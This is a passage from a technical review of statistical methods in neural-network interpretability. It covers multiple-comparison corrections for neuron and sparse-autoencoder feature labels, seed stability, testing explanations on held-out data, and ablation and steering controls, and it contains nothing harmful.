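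Features also vary widely around the average. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, as in the running example. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones.

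These results suggest a test for feature 4,217. The researcher retrains the autoencoder with five new seeds and, without using labels, looks in each run for a feature whose similarity to 4,217 is at least 0.7. A feature that reappears in 95% of runs will turn up in at least four of the five about 98% of the time, and one that reappears in 5% of runs will almost never do so. The researcher then scores each match on the confirmation prompts.

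Rescoring the matches on the discovery prompts would prove little, because features that point in nearly the same direction usually have similar activations on the same prompts. Any chance effect that raised the original feature's score would usually raise theirs too. Searching each new autoencoder for its own best feature would also be misleading, since the best of 16,384 noise features scores about 0.66 every time.

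Running several seeds also lets the researcher choose among them. In one of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used the seed with the best F1 for each autoencoder setting, but they also checked the mean over seeds and found similar results. Reporting the mean, or every seed's score, avoids a winner's curse among the seeds.

If feature 4,217 does not reappear in another run, it may still respond to medical requests in the autoencoder that produced it, but the broader claim that the model has this particular feature fails. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divides the region differently. The model may therefore represent the concept reliably even though no single feature does. The researcher could test this with a probe on the whole region.

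## Naming the concept after looking at the unit

In the searches so far, researchers mostly started with a concept and looked for a matching unit, but they can also start with a unit and look for a concept. Suppose removing feature 4,217 changes the model's answers, but nobody knows what the feature responds to. A researcher could score it against a fixed list of 1,000 labelled concepts and keep the best match. Alternatively, the researcher or a language model could read the texts that activate the feature most and write a description. The usual corrections for multiple comparisons still work with the fixed list, because the number of candidates is known. Nobody can count the alternatives to a written description, so testing it requires fresh data.

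### Picking the best concept from a list

INVERT, a 2023 method, searches a list of concepts and labels a neuron with the one that has the highest AUC. Bykov and colleagues ran it on 50,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. They added 473 broader categories, such as "motor vehicle". For each label they report the ordinary p-value for a single AUC, from the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether a neuron's activations rank higher on images with the concept than on the rest.

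That p-value is correct for a concept named in advance, but the test as they describe it does not correct for picking the best of many concepts. They report that all the labels in their figures are significant at the 5% level, and that one neuron's labels all have p < 0.005. If the 1,000 classes give independent results, a neuron that responds to none of them still has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of reaching p < 0.005 for at least one.

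With 50 images of a class among 50,000, the AUC of a noise neuron has a standard deviation of 0.041, as in the running example. The highest AUC across 1,000 classes therefore averages about 0.63. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 concepts requires p < 0.00005, or an AUC of about 0.67. Labeling all 512 neurons in a layer raises the number of comparisons to 512,000 and the required AUC to about 0.72.

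INVERT can also join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are about 530 million ways to choose three of the 1,473 concepts, before counting the ways to join them, but longer labels raise the chance of a high AUC by luck less than one might expect from this number. If three classes don't overlap and have equally many images, the AUC of "A or B or C" is close to the average of their separate AUCs. Using OR to join the classes that score highest by chance therefore gives a slightly lower AUC than the best of them alone. Bykov and colleagues found a similar pattern in real neurons, where the highest AUC usually went to a single class when they set no minimum size for a label.

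The missing correction probably changes few of INVERT's conclusions. Kopf and colleagues tested its labels on newly generated pictures for 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks, and the average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. Chance alone would not produce averages this high on new pictures.

A more serious problem is that the null hypothesis is too easy to reject. Kopf and colleagues also gave output neurons random labels. In ResNet18, a small image classifier, these had an average AUC of 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.21. Using only 50 generated pictures per label would produce a standard deviation of about 0.04, so most of the spread must be real. For example, a neuron for coffee mugs may well respond to teapots and hardly at all to sharks. If the scores are roughly normal, about 30% of random labels would pass the Mann–Whitney test in the right direction, and about one in six would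 pass even the corrected cutoff of 0.67. On a list of 1,000 concepts, around 170 labels would be "significant" for one neuron, and the p-value can't show which of them describes it best.

### How far the winning score can be from the truth

To compare labels, a researcher needs to know how accurate their scores are. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives a limit on the error that holds for every concept on the list at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no concept's measured AUC differs from its true AUC by more than

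r = √[ln(2M/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)],

where M is the number of concepts, n is the number of inputs, and ρ is the share of inputs that have the concept. The derivation is a Bonferroni correction: it allows each concept a δ/M chance of a larger error. The table shows the result for δ = 5%.

| Concepts on the list | Largest error with 100 + 100 prompts | Prompts needed for an error of at most 0.05, half with the concept |
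|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | about 8,500 |
| 20,000 | 0.37 | about 10,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | about 14,000 |

The error grows slowly with the length of the list because M appears inside a logarithm. Going from one concept to 1,000 requires about three times as many prompts, and going from 1,000 to a million requires less than double that number.

Rare concepts require more data. Each ImageNet class accounts for only 50 of the 50,000 photographs, and putting these numbers into the formula gives 0.33 again. For a single class, the 50,000 photographs therefore give no tighter a bound than 200 balanced prompts. If the measured AUC for a class is 0.96, the true AUC is only guaranteed to be at least 0.63.

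These guarantees are conservative because they hold for any distribution of activations. For a noise unit in the running example, the normal approximation gives an error of 0.08 for one concept and 0.17 for 1,000, about half the bound.

The paper also shows that the chosen concept's true score is at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. With 200 balanced prompts and 1,000 concepts, 2r is 0.65, which is more than the distance between chance and a perfect score, so the bound is uninformative. With 8,500 prompts, it falls to 0.10. Even then, the best concept on the list may be a poor description if the list lacks the right one.

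The paper checks the theory in a simulation with 1,000 invented concepts and a neuron that is on for 5% of inputs. With n inputs, the loss from picking the wrong concept shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it took four times as many inputs. Accuracy converged fastest, followed by AUC. But fast convergence is a poor reason to choose accuracy as the score. A concept that appears in one input in 1,000 and has nothing to do with this neuron still agrees with it on 94.9% of inputs, because the neuron is usually off and the concept is usually absent. In another of the paper's simulations, a concept present on 60% of the inputs that turn the neuron on has an accuracy of only 96%.

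### Attaching uncertainty to a label

Instead of a single label, a researcher can report a set of plausible ones. The same paper does this by bootstrapping, which means drawing inputs at random from the data, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size:

1. Make 100 resampled data sets.
2. Run the labelling method on each one and record the winning concept.
3. Count how often each concept wins.
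4. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to the set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The paper applied this to Network Dissection, the overlap method described earlier, and to CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons using a network trained to match pictures with captions. Both used the same list of about 1,200 concepts. The table shows the average share of runs in which the top label won and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

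| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% (2.1) | 67% (3.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% (1.3) | 51% (5.9) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% (7.0) | 54% (5.6) |

Reporting only one label per neuron hides this variation. On ConvNeXt-Base, most reruns of Network Dissection would typically give a neuron a different label from the one reported. The method also takes little compute, because it computes the network's activations only once. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

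A concept can win a low share of resamples even when the neuron is easy to describe, because near-synonyms divide the wins between them. A researcher should therefore group near-synonyms before counting. A high share can mislead too, because every resample comes from the same data. If two concepts fit a neuron equally well, one will still score higher on the original inputs by luck, and it will then tend to win the resamples as well. About one time in ten, it will win at least 95% of them.

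The paper proves a lower limit on the chance that the set contains the right concept, but the proof wrongly treats the resamples as independent draws of new data. It also assumes that the right concept's true score beats every other by some margin, and nobody knows that margin in practice. With 200 balanced prompts and 1,000 concepts, the theorem requires a margin of 0.65 for the resamples to pick the right concept 95% of the time. The set is useful for describing how much the label varies across resamples, but the 95% is not a confidence level.

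### Descriptions written from the top examples

Most descriptions of autoencoder features come from a language model that has read examples of the feature's activations. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes tools for this, instructs the model in one prompt to list a few interesting tokens, look for patterns in them, note what the texts have in common, list the tokens that the feature makes more likely, and then write an explanation. This is a search over concepts, although nobody records which concepts were considered.

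The earlier bound is little help if every possible description counts as a candidate. There are about 10⁴³ strings of ten words from a vocabulary of 20,000. With that many candidates, the bound on the AUC's error with 200 balanced prompts is above 1, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 82,000 prompts. Most of those strings are nonsense that a language model would never propose, but nobody knows how many it might have proposed. If the researcher fixes the description and then scores it on fresh prompts, M is 1 and the multiple-comparisons problem disappears.

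The examples used to interpret a neuron are another source of error. In 2021, researchers studying BERT found that a neuron could appear to encode one simple concept when it was encoding something much more complex. The sentences that activated it most in one data set suggested a clear meaning, but those in another data set suggested a different one. The same happened with weighted combinations of neurons, so using learned directions doesn't avoid the problem. The researchers attributed these misleading results partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, since any common collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They recommended testing a proposed meaning on several data sets.

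Suppose a feature's activation is normally distributed over ordinary texts, and its average is two standard deviations higher on texts about medication. In a collection of 100,000 texts, 1% are about medication. About 18 of the 20 texts that activate the feature most will then be about medication, so any reader would name it a medication feature. But only about 18% of all the texts that activate it more than two standard deviations above the ordinary average are about medication.

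Now suppose the feature responds as strongly to deadlines as to medication. A second collection contains legal letters that never mention medication, but 1% of them discuss a deadline. About 18 of the 20 letters that activate the feature most will be about deadlines. Two careful readers, each using a different collection, would give the feature different names, and each name would fit 90% of that reader's top examples.

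Some newer methods do more than read the top examples once. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the results. This should catch errors that a single reading would miss, but every text the agent uses in its experiments becomes discovery data. If an agent tried 20 explanations that predict no better than chance on 100 texts, with the feature active on half of them, the best explanation would average about 59% accuracy. The final explanation therefore needs a test on texts the agent has never used.

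Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, use no examples when labelling a feature. They insert the feature's direction into a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can then describe features outside its training set. Because it is not given texts that activate those features, any text can serve as confirmation data for their descriptions. The descriptions can still be wrong or too vague, so they need the same tests as any others.

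### Testing a written description

In the usual test, a second language model uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature. The result depends heavily on which texts the researcher chooses.

The texts that activate the neuron should be new and should come from its whole range of activation. Kopf and colleagues criticize studies that ask people to describe the images that activate a neuron most and then compare those descriptions with an automatic label. Agreement shows that the label fits those top images, which may not be typical of the neuron.

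The choice of inactive texts matters just as much. Suppose feature 4,217 is active only for texts that give a dose, such as "take two tablets", but its description is "medical advice", which is too broad. The researcher tests the description on 50 active texts and 50 inactive ones drawn at random from the web, where perhaps 2% of texts contain medical advice. A judge who follows the description will be right about 99% of the time. If the inactive texts are instead medical advice without a dose, the judge will call all 100 texts active and be right half the time.

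In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for close negatives of this kind, sentences that resemble a feature's active examples but do not activate it. They report that existing explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings, and that close negatives expose biases in existing methods. They also have the explainer write a description in separate components and refine it step by step, which suits a feature that responds to both medication and deadlines. In a follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) add words suspected of activating a feature to unrelated texts and have a language model construct counterexamples. No feature they tested met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

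A researcher should also check how well other features' descriptions score. Suppose the researcher has descriptions of 100 features and scores all of them on feature 4,217's texts. If that feature's own description ranks first, the p-value is 1/100 under the null hypothesis that it was matched to the feature at random. If it scores 0.80 but the others average 0.72, most of the 0.80 comes from something they share, such as vague wording or a judge that can guess which texts look unusual. This baseline is harder to beat than shuffled labels because it preserves the real associations between a unit and unrelated concepts. A description can lose harmlessly to another feature's if both features respond to the same thing, so the researcher should read the descriptions that beat it.

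The random labels that Kopf and colleagues gave to output neurons are close to a swapped-description baseline. In the hidden layers, they also tested MILAN, a method that writes free-text descriptions of image neurons. Its descriptions had average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65 across the six networks, not much better than the random labels. The test may partly explain these low scores, because it relies on an image generator, and MILAN often wrote phrases such as "white areas" or "nothing" that are hard to turn into useful images.

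A description that scores higher than the swapped descriptions is specific to its feature, but the feature may not be a result of training. Descriptions of features in random networks can also fit well, and Korznikov and colleagues got nearly the same scores from partly random autoencoders as from trained ones.

### Labels tested on newly retrieved images

Two studies of a method called Concept Induction follow much of this advice. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) examined 64 neurons near the end of a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia-derived classes for the description that best separated the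 two groups.

They searched Google Images for each label and used 80% of the resulting pictures to check it. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of those pictures activated the neuron. They used the remaining 20% in a Mann–Whitney test comparing the neuron's activations on pictures for its own label with its activations on pictures for other neurons' labels.

Fifty neurons were active enough to get a label, and each label sorted at least 96% of the original images correctly, but only 20 labels were confirmed on the new pictures. The label "paper towels, jar" had sorted 99.9% of the original images correctly, but none of the 87 new pictures activated its neuron. Part of the reason for the gap is that the score behaves like accuracy. If few images strongly activate a neuron, a label that applies to almost no images will sort nearly all of them correctly, and the huge hierarchy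 being searched contained many such labels.

Testing with new pictures also separated labels that had nearly tied on the original images. For one neuron, "crosswalk" had scored 0.994 and "bushes, bush" had scored 0.993. The neuron activated on 89% of the new pictures for "crosswalk" and 48% of those for "bushes, bush".

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection. Of 64 neurons, 32 had confirmed labels, and 29 of those were significant on the held-out fifth. Both studies compared each p-value with 0.05 separately. Applying the standard corrections to the p-values they printed gives these counts:

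| Study | Labels tested | p < 0.05 | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Sen Sarma and colleagues | 32 | 29 | 29 | 28 | 26 |

Correction changes little because the families of tests are small. The researchers fixed the labels before testing them on the held-out pictures, so the search through two million classes doesn't add to the number of tests to correct for. With so few tests, Holm's method improves more on Bonferroni than it did among 16,384 features.

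The results are weaker as evidence about what the neurons encode. The rule for confirming a label uses only pictures of the concept, so a neuron that was always active would pass. In the 2025 study, 99% of the "fence" pictures activated the "fence" neuron, but so did 78% of the pictures for other labels. Its p-value on the held-out pictures was 0.0006, which is still easily significant after correction, but the test statistic corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.72. The 32 neurons also have only 24 distinct labels between them, and six neurons are labelled "snowy mountain".

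Pictures returned by the same search resemble one another, much like prompts from the same template. A stricter test would treat each label as a single observation and check whether a neuron's own label has the highest average activation of the 24. The smallest possible p-value for one neuron is then 1/24, or about 0.04, so no single neuron could pass a correction for 32 tests. The 32 neurons together could still provide strong evidence for the method, because if labels were assigned at random, only one or two neurons should have their highest average activation on their own label.

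The 2024 study also shows how several labels can pass the same tests for one neuron. Dalal and colleagues labelled the same neurons with CLIP-Dissect and with GPT-4, which proposed labels after reading lists of the objects in the images. Concept Induction called one neuron "night table", CLIP-Dissect called it "dresser" and GPT-4 called it "bedroom". All three labels were confirmed and were highly significant on the held-out pictures. The comparison pictures mostly showed streets, kitchens and other unrelated things, so a label for anything typical of a bedroom could have passed. Choosing between the labels would require pictures of bedrooms without night tables and of night tables outside bedrooms.

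## From a significant association to a specific and causal role

If a researcher tests each label only against chance, adding more pictures can't show whether a neuron detects night tables or bedrooms. With enough data, even a slight association becomes significant, so one neuron can pass the test for many labels, and many neurons can pass it for the same label. To claim that a neuron encodes a concept, the researcher also has to compare that concept with its rivals and test what happens when the neuron's activity is altered.

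### When every small effect becomes significant

In a randomized trial, researchers normally decide in advance which outcome to measure. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, instead pass photographs or videos of the participants through a pretrained network and a sparse autoencoder, then test every feature for a difference between treated and untreated participants. If the treatment makes people wear glasses, the feature for glasses should differ. If other features also respond a little to glasses, their averages will differ a little too. As the sample grows, all of these features become significant, even after a Bonferroni correction. They call this problem the "paradox of exploratory causal inference".

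The proof is short. If the treatment has a true effect τⱼ on feature j, the test statistic with n participants is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of

√n × τⱼ/σ,

where σ depends on the noise. The Bonferroni cutoff depends on the number of features but not on n. For a two-sided test of 16,384 features it is about 4.67. The mean therefore grows without limit while the cutoff stays put, and the chance of missing any one affected feature falls to zero. The chance of missing at least one of them cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it falls to zero as well. The same thing happens with a fixed number of participants if the treatment effects grow.

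Mencattini and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation. The outcome Y has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is τ higher in the treated group. The main channel equals Y, and each of the other, "leaky" channels is independent noise plus 0.01 × Y. With τ = 1, the main channel separates treated from untreated participants with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.503 for each leaky channel. As the sample size or the treatment effect increased, the tests eventually flagged all the leaky channels. The table shows how quickly this would happen with τ = 1 and 16,383 leaky channels.

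| Participants | Leaky channels that pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 100,000 | about 16 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10,300 |
| 4,000,000 | all 16,383 |

If the treatment effect were ten times as strong, a hundredth as many participants would give about the same counts.

The treatment affects these channels, so they are true positives and the correction is working properly. But a significant difference between the groups does not show that a channel is about the outcome.

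A language model can easily read a million prompts, while few trials have a million participants. Real features can also leak far more than these, so even a large effect does not show that a feature is about the concept. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test on 300 prompts, 105 of the 146 significant features had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) above 0.8 in absolute value, which researchers usually call a large effect. The largest, 2.93, belonged to the feature for the word "keys".

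### Removing leaked effects one feature at a time

Mencattini and colleagues propose a remedy called Neural Effect Search:

1. Compare treated with untreated participants on every feature, using a Bonferroni correction.
2. Among the features that pass, keep the one with the largest difference.
3. Divide the participants into strata with similar activations on the kept feature, for example above and below its median.
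4. Test the remaining features again by comparing treated with untreated participants within each stratum and averaging the results.
5. Keep the largest difference that passes, add that feature to the ones that define the strata, and continue until no feature passes.

A feature that differs only because it leaks information about glasses should no longer differ among people whose glasses feature is equally active.

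Two strata are too coarse to do this fully. In the simulation with τ = 1, treated people still have higher outcomes than untreated people within each half, so a median split removes only about 63% of the leaked difference. With about nine times as many participants, the leaky channels would pass again. The full method also fits a regression within each treatment group and subtracts what the kept features predict. This removes the rest of the leak if it is linear, as it is here.

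Grouping people by something that the treatment changed can also create differences between treated and untreated people. Suppose the treatment and old age both make people wear glasses. Among people with glasses, the untreated ones will be older on average, so a feature for grey hair will seem to respond to the treatment. The proof that the method finds the right features assumes that this bias is small and that each real effect has its own feature, which responds to that effect more strongly than to any other.

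Mencattini and colleagues tested Neural Effect Search on photographs of celebrities, using an autoencoder with 9,216 features and simulated trials where the treatment changed how often people wore glasses and hats. As the samples or effects grew, every method returned the best feature for glasses and the best one for hats, but the precision of the standard corrections dropped sharply because they also returned many leaky features. Neural Effect Search kept its precision high. Ranking features by effect size did not solve the problem for the other methods, because when they had to return exactly two features, they usually returned the strongest one and another that leaked from it. Bonferroni did protect against chance findings, since it returned almost nothing when the treatment had no effect.

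This scoring accepts only one feature per concept, which favours Neural Effect Search. Several features tracked glasses moderately well, and a researcher who wants all of them would not consider them mistakes.

The method also found two features in a real trial with 44 videos of ants. One matched grooming, which earlier studies had shown to respond to the treatment. The other matched a coloured mark in the background that happened to appear more often with one treatment. The background feature was a separate effect, not a leak from grooming, but only someone who understood the experiment could tell it was irrelevant. Mencattini and colleagues skipped the Bonferroni correction here because the sample was small. With 4,608 features, about 230 could pass the first round by chance, so the main reason to believe the grooming result is that it agrees with the earlier studies.

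### Testing against a minimum effect and against rivals

A simpler defence is to test each feature against the smallest effect that would matter, fixed in advance, instead of against zero. In the running example, the null hypothesis could be that a feature's AUC is at most 0.70. To pass a Bonferroni correction, a feature would then need a measured AUC of about 0.87 with 100 prompts of each kind, or about 0.72 with 10,000 of each. A larger sample makes this test better at excluding weak features, whereas a test against 0.50 with 10,000 prompts of each kind would pass any feature with a measured AUC above about 0.52.

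*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses a rule of this kind in the physics part of its study. A program infers an undetected particle when the charge going into a process differs from the charge coming out. Small calibration errors can make this difference highly significant, so the program ignores any imbalance below 6% of the input charge, three times the measurement noise. It would therefore also miss a real particle carrying 5% of the charge, even though the imbalance would be 31 standard errors from zero.

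A minimum effect does not establish specificity, because a feature can be strongly associated with a concept while tracking something broader. Suppose feature 4,217 is on for 80% of requests for any kind of advice and for 10% of other prompts. All 100 medical prompts are requests for advice, but only 20 of the 100 non-medical prompts are. The feature is on for 24% of the non-medical prompts, so its AUC is 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.24)/2 = 0.78, which easily passes the Bonferroni correction. If the researcher compares the medical prompts with 100 requests for legal and financial advice, the AUC falls to 0.50.

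A researcher who claims that a feature encodes medical advice should list the likely rivals, such as advice in general, medical vocabulary and worried language, and write prompts that separate each one from medical advice. If the claim is that the feature responds more strongly to medical advice than to any of these rivals, every comparison has to pass at the 5% level, but no correction for the number of rivals is needed. If the claim is false, it fails for at least one rival, and the test against that rival has at most a 5% chance of passing. Adding rivals makes the claim harder to establish, unlike searching through more features, which makes a false positive more likely.

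### Enriched features under ablation

The interpretability part of *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, from October 2026, measured how often a strong association comes with a specific causal effect. The experimenters trained autoencoders on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used 60% of the text to train the autoencoders, 20% to assign each feature a concept, and the last 20% to test the effect of removing the feature. A feature's concept was the next token that was most enriched when the feature was active. They required an enrichment of at least 4, which means the token came next at least four times as often as usual.

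They checked this criterion with four null features in each layer: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed the criterion, with enrichments of at most 1.2. The paper acknowledges that this was an easy test. The real features used to make the noisy copies had enrichments between 137 and 187, and the noise removed nearly all of that enrichment.

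The experimenters then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. For each one, they subtracted its contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the feature's concept, ΔL(concept), and all other tokens, ΔL(other). The score was

S = [ΔL(concept) − ΔL(other)] / standard error.

The experimenters counted an ablation as support for the concept if S was above 1.96 and predictions of the concept got worse. For each selected feature, they also tested up to three control features on the same concept. These controls came from the same layer and had similar firing rates and activation strengths but different concepts.

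Of the 600 features, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the last 20% of the text, and another four had no suitable control. The concept for 118 of those 191 features was "send", as in the name "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in a single article and never in the test text. Without a separate test text, these features could have looked like 118 separate successes.

Ablation supported a specific effect for 45% of the remaining 405 features, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore evidence of a specific effect, but more than half of these very strongly enriched features did not show one. The experimenters did not correct the 405 tests for multiple comparisons, but this matters little because chance would account for only about ten of the 183 successes.

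The 0.5% figure slightly understates how often the controls succeeded, because a set of controls counted as a success only if most of them passed. Using one control per feature gives 2%, which is the fairer comparison with 45%. The experimenters disclose that they made several changes to the analysis, including splitting the data three ways and redefining the concepts, after a first run gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for the controls. The rate for the selected features barely changed, so the main finding does not seem to depend on these choices, although the exact rate for the controls does.

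The choice of intervention changed the outcome more. When the experimenters activated each feature where it was normally silent, 65% of the 405 features had a specific effect on their concept. These included 100 of the 222 features that ablation had not supported. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the features. But activation was not the experimenters' planned main test, and they ran it without matched controls, so nobody knows how many arbitrary features would also have passed.

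They also ran positive controls, which should pass if the test works. For each concept, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases the model's score for the concept's token, and removed it. In two layers of Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In two layers of Pythia-410M, it detected 55% and 7%, and in the layer with 7% detection, removing the direction usually hurt other tokens more than the concept's token.

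The misses in Pythia-410M are therefore hard to interpret. The positive controls may have been flawed, because the same test supported 42% of real features in the layer where it detected only 7% of those controls. In Pythia-160M, ablation supported 40% of enriched features and none of the matched controls. The misses there are more informative, but a test that detects a direction chosen for its strong effect may still miss a real feature with a weaker effect.

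S also compares the concept with the average of all other tokens, not with the tokens most closely related to it, so a feature that helps the model predict ten related words could pass the test for any one of them.

### "Reasoning" features and inserted cue words

Alternative explanations are especially hard to rule out for abstract concepts. Researchers have looked for reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary text, but the solutions also contain far more words such as "wait" and "therefore". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether such words explain the difference in activations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026).

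They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, and took the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d from each. In the main results, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, which corresponds to AUCs between about 0.68 and 0.77 if activations are roughly normal. With a thousand texts of each kind, these AUCs are far above what chance could produce.

For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary web text, either at the start, spread throughout, in place of other words, as short phrases, or with the words that usually precede them. This made 45% to 90% of the features noticeably more active (d of at least 0.2), and the effect was large (d of at least 0.8) for 23% to 66%.

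Each feature's category came from its strongest effect across all the insertion methods, so this was also a search. With a thousand texts in each group, chance would almost never produce a d of 0.2, so the choice of comparison matters more than the search. The baseline was the same text without insertions. Inserting words that do not activate the feature would show how much of the change comes from disrupting the text.

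Features that did not respond to inserted words went through a second test. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what it detected. The model then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that should not activate it. It had up to ten rounds to find three successful examples of each kind. It classified none of the 248 features tested this way as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

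This is strong evidence against calling these features "reasoning features" on the basis of a contrast between two sets of texts. The zero is less informative, because a thorough search can find exceptions for almost any feature. A feature that responds to 90% of texts with its concept would miss about three of 30 ordinary paraphrases. Running the same procedure on features with well-established concepts, such as Arabic script, would show how often it rejects valid ones.

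Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might prefer cue words. Suppose a reasoning text produces a fixed cue of strength a in one direction, plus a component of overall strength b spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. A penalty of size λ on the autoencoder's activations shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets the small ones to zero. The share of the spread-out component's energy that survives is at most

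√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b).

With 100 other directions and λ = 0.4b, at most about 5% of the strength remains, while a cue with a = b keeps 80%. The language model may therefore represent reasoning well across many directions while the autoencoder's individual features mostly respond to the cues. This is a simplified model of an autoencoder, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that language models lack representations of reasoning.

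### Ablating features for single tokens

Features for a single word should be the easiest case if abstract concepts are the hardest. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026) studied features whose direction closely matched the model's vector for one token. The experimenters removed each feature wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They paired each feature with a control from the same autoencoder whose average activation was within a factor of two of the feature's.

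One test per layer compared all the single-token features with their controls, and a single Benjamini–Hochberg correction covered the 208 layers in seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logits significantly more than removing controls did.

The size of the effect varied much more than its significance. With one autoencoder family on Gemma 2 2B, the effect was significant in all 26 layers. The average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers, which lowers the odds of the token by 2%, and −0.262 in the last quarter, which lowers them by 23%. Significance in a layer is also evidence about its features as a group, not about any particular one. Across six models, only 13% of the features for content nouns changed their token's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers and digits.

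Part of the result follows from how the experimenters chose the features. Removing a direction that matches a token's vector tends to lower that token's logit, especially near the output. To address this, they compared some of the features with controls that matched token vectors equally well, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases. Another limitation is that these features are often active where the model has just processed the token. The logit then measures how strongly the model predicts that the same token will come next, which is only one of the ways it might use the feature.

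The autoencoder also affected the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were significant in 31 of 32 layers, but for 98% of the features, removal worsened the token's rank among possible next tokens by no more than about a factor of two. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other features compensated for the loss. But the experimenters measured the rank at the same layer, immediately after removal, so later parts of the model could not have compensated. Either other features were already supplying most of the token's score, or the removed feature had contributed little.

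### Interventions are searched too

A researcher running an intervention must choose which features to change, how strongly, at which tokens, on which prompts and how to measure success. Suppose they steer 20 features by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations. They try five strengths and three sets of 50 prompts, which gives 300 combinations. If a behaviour normally occurs on half of the prompts and steering does nothing, the best of 300 independent combinations will still show it on about 70%.

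The usual corrections for multiple comparisons apply here, and Khera's e-values let a researcher correct ablation tests while results are still coming in. But these corrections deal only with chance, and adding a large vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour whatever the vector represents. The researcher therefore also needs matched control features for comparison.

In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B to twice their maximum activation. Amplifying one of them reduced the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. The feature might interfere with reasoning, or any amplification of that size might damage the model. Steering with unrelated features at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

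The controls must go through the same search as the reported feature. If the researcher tests 20 features at 15 settings each and reports the best result, each control run should test 20 matched features at the same 15 settings and keep only the best result. If the reported result beats all 19 control runs, p = 1/20. Comparing it with the average control at one fixed setting would fail to account for the search, as would shuffling the labels without repeating the search.

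Some criteria for selecting features cause less bias than others. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that many interpretable features are poor for steering, and proposes choosing features that most change the model's next-token probabilities. This favours features with large effects but doesn't use the behaviour the researcher wants to change. Picking the feature with the best result on that behaviour reintroduces the winner's curse.

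Researchers also choose how many features to remove. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that ablating the top 50 features caused drops of 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 percentage points with three autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. The post recommends showing the whole curve as more features are removed, since a single number depends on how many the researcher chose to remove.

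### When ablation has no effect

When ablating a feature doesn't change a model's behavior, a common reply is that the feature matters but has a substitute. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind a model's assistant persona, gives two reasons to expect this. Several features may share one representation, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model may also reconstruct the removed information from another token. The study therefore steers features in both directions instead of ablating them, though it acknowledges that steering pushes activations outside their normal range.

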